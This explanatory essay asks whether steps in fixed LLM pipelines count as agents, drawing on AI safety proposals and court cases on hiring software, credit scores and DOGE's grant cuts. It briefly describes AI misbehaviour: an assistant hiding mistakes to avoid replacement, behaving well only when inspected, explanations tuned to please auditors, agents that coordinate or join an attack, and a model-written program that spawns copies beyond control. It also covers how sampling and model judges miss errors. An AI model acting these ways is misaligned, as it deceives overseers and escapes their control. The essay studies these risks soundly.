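Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. They care whether a system is an agent because many of their worries depend on the system having goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a long line of arguments that a capable system will tend to protect itself and gain power whatever its final goal is, because both help with almost any goal.

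Suppose an office assistant works for months on registering every employee's dog. Access to more staff records would help it, as would staying switched on, and so might hiding a mistake that could lead its developers to replace it. None of this would help a filter call in the document pipeline. The call ends with a "yes" or a "no", extra access would not change what the code does with that word, and the input contains nothing about whether the company plans to change models. Keeping up a lie across calls would also be hard, because each call has no record of what earlier ones said.

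Even so, a model without memory can mislead people consistently. For example, a tendency in its weights to drop every passage that criticised one supplier would affect every call. The model could behave well during an inspection only if something in the input revealed that it was being inspected.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes in the world to others) and intelligence. They think the worst dangers require all three, so removing one would prevent most ways of losing control. The document pipeline can contain a very intelligent model, but its affordances are tiny. It is less clear whether the pipeline is goal-directed. By their definition, a classifier trained only to match its data has no goal, but one that counts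 one class double has a preference. A developer who tells the filter to reply "yes" when in doubt has arguably given it a preference too, though hardly a dangerous one.

### Drexler's bounded tasks

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against giving an ambitious task to a single agent that makes its own plans and carries them out. In his "open agency", some models propose plans, others criticise them, and people use the criticisms to choose a plan. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps. Drexler also calls such designs role architectures, because they define roles and leave open which system fills each one. The same very capable model could fill them all.

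The proposal rests on Drexler's claim that language models have no agency. They learn to predict text and produce varied outputs in response to prompts, and people discard most of those outputs. Drexler accepts that a model can play an agent if prompted to, and that some of these characters have threatened people or talked of conquering the world. His claim best fits models trained only to predict text. Companies now train most models further by rewarding certain replies, which may give the models lasting tendencies that appear unprompted.

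Drexler compares the two designs on four familiar worries. The last column of this table applies the same worries to the document pipeline.

| Worry | Single agent | Open agency | Document pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting correction | May defend its goals against change | Receives its goals as prompts | The developer edits the instructions |
| Secret plans | May keep its plans internal | Passes its plans on in readable form | Makes no plans |
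| Seeking power | An open-ended goal may encourage it | Each task has limits on time and money | Stops after 22 calls |
| Wrong goals | People may get only one chance to set them | People keep directing the work | The developer can change them between questions |

Most of the safety comes from the limits on each task. In Drexler's example of planning a trip, the bounded task is making the reservations. If the booking system has a fixed budget and a list of approved hotels, the worst it can do is book the wrong room. An open agency can still contain agents, so it is less restricted than a fixed pipeline, and its safety depends on how tightly people set the limits.

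One reader objected in the comments that well-behaved parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole, because there would be strong pressure within the system to get a larger budget. Another replied that the system could put the same question to 10 or 20 other models and reject any plan that differed much from theirs. This would catch one bad model among many good ones, but not a mistake they all made.

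### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought proposed a different safeguard, in which developers improve a system by judging whether each part does its own job properly. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts this supervision of the process with supervision of outcomes, where developers adjust all the parts until the final results score well. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

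One of Ought's examples resembles the document pipeline. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. The program searches for papers and runs the same checks on each study, such as whether its participants were similar to her, whether it was a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether the risk of bias was acceptable. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none remain, it broadens the question and searches again.

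In the document pipeline, a developer could train the first call on queries written by a good librarian. This would be process supervision, because the librarian's queries show what a good query looks like. The developer could instead reward any queries that lead to highly rated final answers. If the ratings favour permissive answers, this second method may teach the model to write queries that miss the stricter notices. Ought places WebGPT, an OpenAI system that learned to search by the second method, between the two approaches.

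The safety of these pipelines comes from people reading and judging each intermediate result. If training doesn't use a score for the final result, the system cannot learn to inflate that score. This process supervision also suits questions whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a vaccine several decades from now.

Ought conceded that this is hard to maintain. Training a whole system together can almost always improve its score on any one measure, but afterwards the parts may no longer do recognisable jobs. Systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Search-R1 reflects the same trend towards training on outcomes. It does a search task that pipelines also do, and its training rewarded only right answers.

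### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, wants to remove goals from the model itself. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true but would not choose actions. It would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

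Scientist AI would also treat text differently from an ordinary language model. A notice saying that dogs may use the lift would enter its training data as "someone wrote that dogs may use the lift", and the system would then estimate separately whether dogs are allowed to use it. This should let it learn from what people write without adopting their mistakes or aims.

Withholding feedback about outcomes contributes most to safety. Suppose a predictor forecasts every morning how many dogs will come to the office, and employees read the forecast before deciding whether to bring theirs. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true, it would favour forecasts that influenced employees in a predictable way. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training the predictor on a fixed set of data. Developers may use later events as ordinary observations in a new training run,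 but they may not select a predictor because of what its answers caused.

Separate code would handle any actions, and a guardrail would check each answer before releasing it. The guardrail compares the odds of a harmful event if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. For example, if answering raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by

ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.70.

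With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold the answer.

The central result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If all the predictors that could exist before training were grouped by how well they fit the training data, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

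Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These arguments are plausible, but how reassuring the formula is depends on the values of R and C, which the paper supports by reasoning rather than by measurements on a trained system.

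Scientist AI was still mainly a design in 2026. The paper specifies what the text-relabeling step must achieve but does not give a finished method. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the core components. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

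Like this design, the document pipeline gets no feedback about its answers. But the model's maker has usually given it plenty of feedback during training, by rewarding replies that people liked. Bengio and colleagues consider such rewards a source of unintended goals. A fixed pipeline limits what the model could do to pursue those goals, but does not remove them.

### Will tools stay tools?

Holden Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user. He called such a system a tool, in contrast to an agent, which acts on its own conclusions. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people to turn tools into agents, because a system that waits for a person to approve every step is slower. Gwern also argued that agents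 become more capable because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on.

Coding has gone largely as Gwern expected, since developers now usually let the model choose its own steps. The same pressure would apply even to a pure predictor. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach a goal, and have a program carry out each answer. The program and the unchanged predictor would together be an agent.

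The pressure is weaker for routine work. In the COBOL experiment, fixed control produced translations of similar quality at a much lower cost for the more complex programs. A company that only wants answers from its handbook may never need an agent. Gwern's argument is strongest for long, open-ended tasks, where a misdirected agent could also do the most damage.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* suggests another reason why developers might abandon a safer design. The essay examines a version of process supervision that Karnofsky later defended, in which training rewards each proposed step for how good it looks to an auditor before anyone carries it out. A model trained this way would not have the project's success as a goal. The essay compares it to an employee who believes, every time she is about to send an email, that the world will end and her boss will then judge her on that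 email alone. She would have no reason to learn from the reply or prepare for next week's meeting.

The essay predicts that future systems that could transform society would lose a great deal of ability, though it allows that existing ones may lose none or even gain some. A relevance filter would lose little, because judging one passage well does not require goals about the future.

### When the answer is a program

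A system that only answers questions can still produce something that acts. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the writer Veedrac imagines a language model with no desires, no memory and no plans beyond one reply. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

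The model can write this program without a hidden wish to become an agent, because it has learned to give effective answers and an agent is an effective way of getting things done. In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines that, if the user had run it, the program might have started copies that improved one another until they got out of control.

That second half depends on many assumptions, including that the copies can repair their own errors and find more computers to run on. One commenter complained that the essay presents an intuition as an argument, and denied that agency and the power to optimise can vary independently. The first half is better supported, since in Claude Code's dynamic workflows a model already writes a script that starts many agents, and ordinary software runs the script.

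How much this problem affects a pipeline depends on how much text each call can return and what the code does with it. In the document pipeline, the 20 filter calls return a total of 20 bits for each question. That is less than three characters of ordinary text, which is too little to contain a program. The last call can return a program, but the code only displays the reply. If the developer added a step that ran any code in the answer, the pipeline would lose this protection even if the model stayed the same.

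Scientist AI has a similar protection as long as it returns only a probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking it for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of goal-seeking. They therefore proposed having a second copy of the system estimate the harm an answer could do before it is released.

### Who reads the intermediate results?

Readable steps protect people only if someone reads them. If the document pipeline answers 1,000 questions a day, it makes 22,000 model calls. Spending five seconds on each output would take more than 30 hours a day, the work of about four full-time employees, so a company that bought the pipeline to save time would soon stop reading them.

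Reading a random sample is more realistic. A 1% sample contains 220 outputs and takes less than 20 minutes. If one output in 1,000 has a particular fault, the chance of finding at least one example in a day is

1 − 0.999²²⁰ ≈ 0.20.

After ten days, it is about 0.89. So sampling can find a recurring fault, but it will probably miss a single serious mistake. After a complaint, someone can still use a stored record to find the "no" that removed the notice.

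People may also misunderstand what they read. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* warns that developers can have a system print out its steps, but can only hope that the printout describes everything important the system is doing. If developers also reward the system for printouts that auditors like, its explanations may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The essay considers this problem much less serious than a system manipulating people into letting it escape, but this problem still makes the audits less useful.

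A filter that returns only "yes" or "no" cannot persuade anyone. An auditor can see exactly what the code will do with the answer, but not why the model chose it. If the model were asked for reasons, they might not be the real explanation, as the contradictory verdicts about Metallica's earnings showed. The auditor can often learn more by checking the answer against the passage.

A developer can also have another model do the reading. LawZero recommends Scientist AI for this, and ordinary language models already do similar work as judges. This solves the shortage of readers, but the second model may overlook the same mistakes as the first.

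### One model behind many pipelines

Shared mistakes can do harm without any agent or goal, just as feedback can make a series of posts more toxic though no call has that goal. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many companies relying on the same model and so sharing its weaknesses, by analogy with a farm whose whole crop is vulnerable to one disease.

Suppose five employers use pipelines to screen job applications, and each pipeline wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same suitable person is

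0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. If all five pipelines use the same model and make exactly the same errors, the chance is one in five. Each employer has the same error rate in both cases, so none of them could discover the difference by checking only its own decisions.

Choosing a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on public tests and a CV-screening task. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with similar designs tended to make the same errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

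This also weakens the proposal to check a plan against other models. Suppose three models vote on whether an answer is correct, and each is wrong 10% of the time. With independent errors, the majority is wrong

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

of the time, or in 2.8% of cases. Now suppose that one answer in 20 misleads all three, and that their other errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong in about 5.8% of cases. Voting still helps, but it can't reduce the error rate below the 5% that the models share.

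In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A guardrail built on a model similar to the one it checks may therefore be weakest on the errors it most needs to catch. A keyword rule or a human reader is often less accurate, but may make different mistakes.

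Agents run on the same few models as pipelines and would share the same errors, so monoculture is no reason to prefer them. A fixed pipeline at least limits what one error can do. If the filter misreads a common phrase, thousands of employees may get wrong answers about their dogs, but the error can't lead the model to take further actions that nobody planned.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents in 2026 that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face in July. A fixed pipeline lacks several ingredients of such an incident: tools the model can choose to use, results that guide its next action, and a way for separate runs to exchange messages.

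## Who answers for what one step decides?

When people harmed by a program's mistake go to court, a judge has to decide who is responsible, whether or not the program passes any of the tests of agency described so far. In three cases from the United States and Europe, judges looked at who had handed over a decision, to whom, and what people did with the software's output. They did not need to ask about loops, tools or lasting goals.

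### Applying criteria or taking part in the decision

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

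The American laws Mobley relied on in *Mobley v. Workday* apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it only sold software. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's main claim go ahead. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape the law by handing a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to another company, and that the company taking on that function can also be liable.

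At that stage Lin had to assume Mobley's account of the facts was true. On that account, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with an employer who sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. The company that made the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, and neither is an email provider that delivers the rejections.

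Lin's examples differ in who set the criterion. In the spreadsheet example, the employer chose the age limit. In another, she imagined a vendor that chose to secretly screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. One line of code could do that with no judgement, yet Lin used the example to show why the law has to reach vendors. The employers would know nothing about the rule, so only the vendor could be liable for intentional discrimination. The word "rote" therefore need not separate keyword rules from language models.

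### The agent is the company

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, as an estate agent does for a seller. Lin held that the company Workday qualified as an agent because of what its tools allegedly did. The software was not a defendant, and the ruling does not depend on whether it had goals, although the order once mentions delegating work to "an automated agent", as if the software itself might be one. Lin cited an earlier case about a company that ran a retirement plan using tables that favoured men. That company was liable because the employer had put it in charge of benefits, and the judges did not discuss whether people or machines did the calculations.

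Chang (2026), in the law review essay *Algorithm as Agent*, lists four conditions for this kind of agency: the principal agrees to the arrangement, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has a right of control, and the agent agrees or does the work. Control is the difficult condition, because an employer can't inspect Workday's rules or watch them being applied. Chang answers that the employer can still switch off features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract, and that a right of control counts even if rarely used. The essay applies all four conditions to Workday, the vendor, so its closing claim that "the algorithm was always the agent" doesn't fit its argument.

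Chang distinguishes agents from suppliers by "decisional weight", meaning how far the vendor's output determines the outcome. A database of candidates without scores has none, while software that rejects people before anyone reads their applications has a great deal. A recommendation falls in between, but if recruiters almost never override it, Chang gives it the same weight as an automatic rejection.

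A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that recruiters are deferring to the software. If the software recommends rejecting 200 applicants and a recruiter rejects 196 of them, she may have followed the recommendations, or she may have read every application and reached the same view. A test with invented applications could show which. If the software recommends rejecting 20 clearly suitable applicants and she rejects 19, she is mostly following the recommendations, but if she rejects only two, she is mostly judging for herself.

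### What is still open in Mobley's case

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she mostly refused Workday's request to throw out later additions to the lawsuit, as CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reported. Workday asked her in November 2026 to break up the age group and refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of people.

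Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday also says most customers never used one of the three features in dispute.

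Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence anyway. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants at both groups of employers.

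The next hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated, or that recruiters followed it. The case has established only that a vendor in Workday's position can be sued as an agent.

### When a score counts as a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

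Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply, for example, if the person has explicitly consented or if national law allows the decision and provides safeguards. Anyone subject to such a decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

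The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard OQ's case, reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges asked the EU's highest court whether producing the score could itself be the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the duties under Article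 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The law firm Michalsons reports that the case went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether German law provides a valid exception.

SCHUFA's calculation is much simpler than a language model, but the probability it produced could still count as a decision because of how lenders used it.

### Applying the ruling to a relevance filter

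On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often prepare decisions that others then make, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. The relevance filter in the document pipeline does this kind of preparatory work. Suppose an employer in the European Union adapts it so that, in each call, the model reads a job application instead of a passage and replies "yes" if the applicant seems suitable. The last column of this table is an attempt to apply the ruling, not something the judges decided.

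| Material in each call | What follows a "no" | Would Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A passage about animals in the office | The code drops the passage | Probably not, because the effect on the employee is usually minor |
| A job application | The code sends a rejection | Yes, so the employer would need an exception |
| A job application | A recruiter confirms almost every "no" | Probably |
| A job application | A recruiter reads every application and decides for herself | Probably not |

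The model does the same thing in the last three rows, and only the use of its reply changes. Unlike in OQ's case, the employer here both runs the filter and rejects the applicant, so it can't shift responsibility to a second company. The argument would then be about whether the recruiter's review was genuine.

A filter that selects evidence about a person is harder to fit under the ruling. Suppose an insurer's pipeline recommends whether to pay a claim, and the filter drops a doctor's letter. The employee in charge reads the recommendation and the documents the filter kept. She can't draw strongly on the decision to drop the letter, or disagree with it, because she doesn't know the letter exists. It probably makes more sense to treat the pipeline's recommendation as the decision, and the filter as part of the logic the insurer would have to explain.

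### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

An American case resembles a single filter call even more closely. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by the Trump administration, had "decisive authority" over which grants to cancel, according to the ruling quoted by the legal site SDNY Blog. They looked for grants connected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects.

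One member of the team, Justin Fox, put hundreds of grant descriptions through ChatGPT, IBTimes UK reports in *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. He asked it, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then explaining briefly, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the organisations that sued, says on its website that DOGE used the replies to identify "DEI programs" and help decide which grants to end.

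In this procedure, the model received a short description and a question, and returned a label and a few words. It was not required to use tools, choose the next step or pursue a goal beyond the reply. By supplying the descriptions, Fox did the job of the orchestration code.

The prompt also put the verdict before the explanation, so unless the model reasoned before replying, it generated "Yes" first and then an explanation to match. An official reviewing these replies would still see a reason beside every "Yes".

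Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it understood the term, according to the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*. He also did not ask it to consider a project's purpose, methods or scholarly content. The model could hardly have done so, because it received only an abbreviated description.

In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. She ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately, according to Minnesota Lawyer. When PBS reported the ruling in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

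The government argued that ChatGPT, rather than government officials, chose the grants. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and writing that its use did not excuse unconstitutional conduct.

In this case, officials used a very narrow kind of model call in a decision about roughly $100 million. The effect of the replies is less clear. The officials chose which grants to cancel, and they may have cancelled some without a "Yes" and might have cancelled others whatever ChatGPT replied. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many grants would have survived without the calls.

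### Discretion without a loop

Fox gave the model discretion by leaving DEI undefined. Discretion is room to choose where the instructions do not settle the answer. A parking attendant who must fine every car without a ticket has almost none, while one who must fine every car parked "inconsiderately" has a great deal, because she must decide what that word covers. She has this discretion even if she plans no further ahead than the other attendant and never sees what happens after she writes the fine.

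A model can therefore have a lot of discretion in a single call and still score near the bottom of the scales researchers use for autonomy and goals. In the document pipeline, the word "helps" gives the filter some discretion. An instruction to keep "strong candidates" would give it much more, and the people affected would have more to lose.

Discretion also differs from error, which requires a right answer. Suppose the ordinary meaning of DEI settles the label for 700 of 1,000 grant descriptions, and the other 300 could reasonably go either way. A model that reads the term broadly replies "Yes" to 240 of the 300, and a model that reads it narrowly replies "Yes" to 90. Choosing one model over the other changes the label on at least 150 grants, yet neither model has made a mistake. An accuracy test on the 700 clear cases would not reveal the difference.

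The person who writes the instructions can reduce this room by defining the term, adding examples, or allowing a third reply, "unclear", that sends the case to a person. A tighter definition may fit unusual cases badly, but it puts the choice in writing, where other people can read it and object before anyone loses a grant.

Discretion also explains Lin's contrast in the Workday case. A vendor whose software applies an employer's criteria by rote has no discretion over who is rejected. In her example of the secret rule about colleges, all the discretion belongs to the vendor that wrote the rule, and none to the tool. A developer can likewise use discretion in designing a pipeline and leave very little to the model.

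Officials also cannot delegate discretion they don't have. DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants, so neither a careful definition of DEI nor a far better model would have made the cancellations lawful.

### Agents in official texts

Discrimination and privacy laws can apply to a pipeline whatever anyone calls it, but some newer official texts deal specifically with AI agents and so have to define them. In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for "agentic AI", apparently the first of its kind, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026). The framework covers "systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents". It acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but says that agents usually do some independent planning and take actions, such as searching the web or creating files, over several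 steps towards a user's goal.

The document pipeline takes several steps to serve a user's request, but the developer planned them all. The pipeline very probably falls outside the Singapore framework, although the framework's use of "usually" leaves some room for argument. It also falls outside the definition in the 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, which requires a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome.

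The two texts could differ on a system in which a model writes a complete plan and ordinary code carries it out. The system plans across multiple steps, as in Singapore's wording, but it lacks the loop that the Australian report requires if the model never sees the results.

California's employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 define "agent" differently, as "any person acting on behalf of an employer" to carry out one of the employer's traditional functions, including by means of an automated decision system. Chang points out that this closely follows Lin's reasoning. A California vendor that runs a fixed pipeline to screen job applicants could be an agent under these rules even though its software contains no AI agent in Singapore's sense.

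A company that wants to know whether it needs special controls for AI agents should therefore look at definitions like Singapore's, but those definitions don't determine whether a rejected applicant can sue.

### Blaming the model and hiding its judgement

One objection to calling a pipeline step an agent is that it gives the people who built or used the step someone else to blame. Calling it a tool is open to the objection that its output then sounds like a measurement, even though someone has left a judgement to it. These cases give both objections some support. The government said that ChatGPT had made the choices. SCHUFA and Workday each said that they had only supplied information or software to the companies that made the choices. The government's and SCHUFA's defences failed, and Workday's has not yet ended the case against it.

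Calling a model a "tool" seems riskier than blaming it, because the word can hide the model's judgement, and a hidden judgement may never reach a court. Blaming the model is an easier excuse for a court to reject. A model has no money and can't be a defendant, so a judge will look for the people behind it, as McMahon did. CNA reports that there has been little litigation over hiring software, and that experts think one reason may be that many applicants don't know when employers use it. Workday's argument about the 15,000 applicants points to the same difficulty, since people can hardly challenge a score if they can't show that they received one.

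Those applicants would need a record of the instruction, the material in the call, the reply, what the program did with the reply, and who approved that arrangement. Switching to the word "agent" would not give them this missing information.

In the office dog example, such a record would show that the wrong answer came from the filter's "no" and the developer's rule for dropping passages. If the employee gets into trouble for bringing her dog, the company is the obvious one to answer for it, since it chose to inform its staff this way. It might then complain to an outside developer, depending on their contract.

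The company that made the model is further removed. Chang argues that a company that only publishes a model for others to run is not their agent, because nobody has delegated anything to it. The essay also discusses a defamation case that OpenAI won in 2025. A journalist had written the prompt, read ChatGPT's output and recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false. Chang infers from this that the journalist was still the one deciding. The employee also wrote her own question, but she never saw the passage that the filter dropped, so she had much less chance of noticing the mistake.
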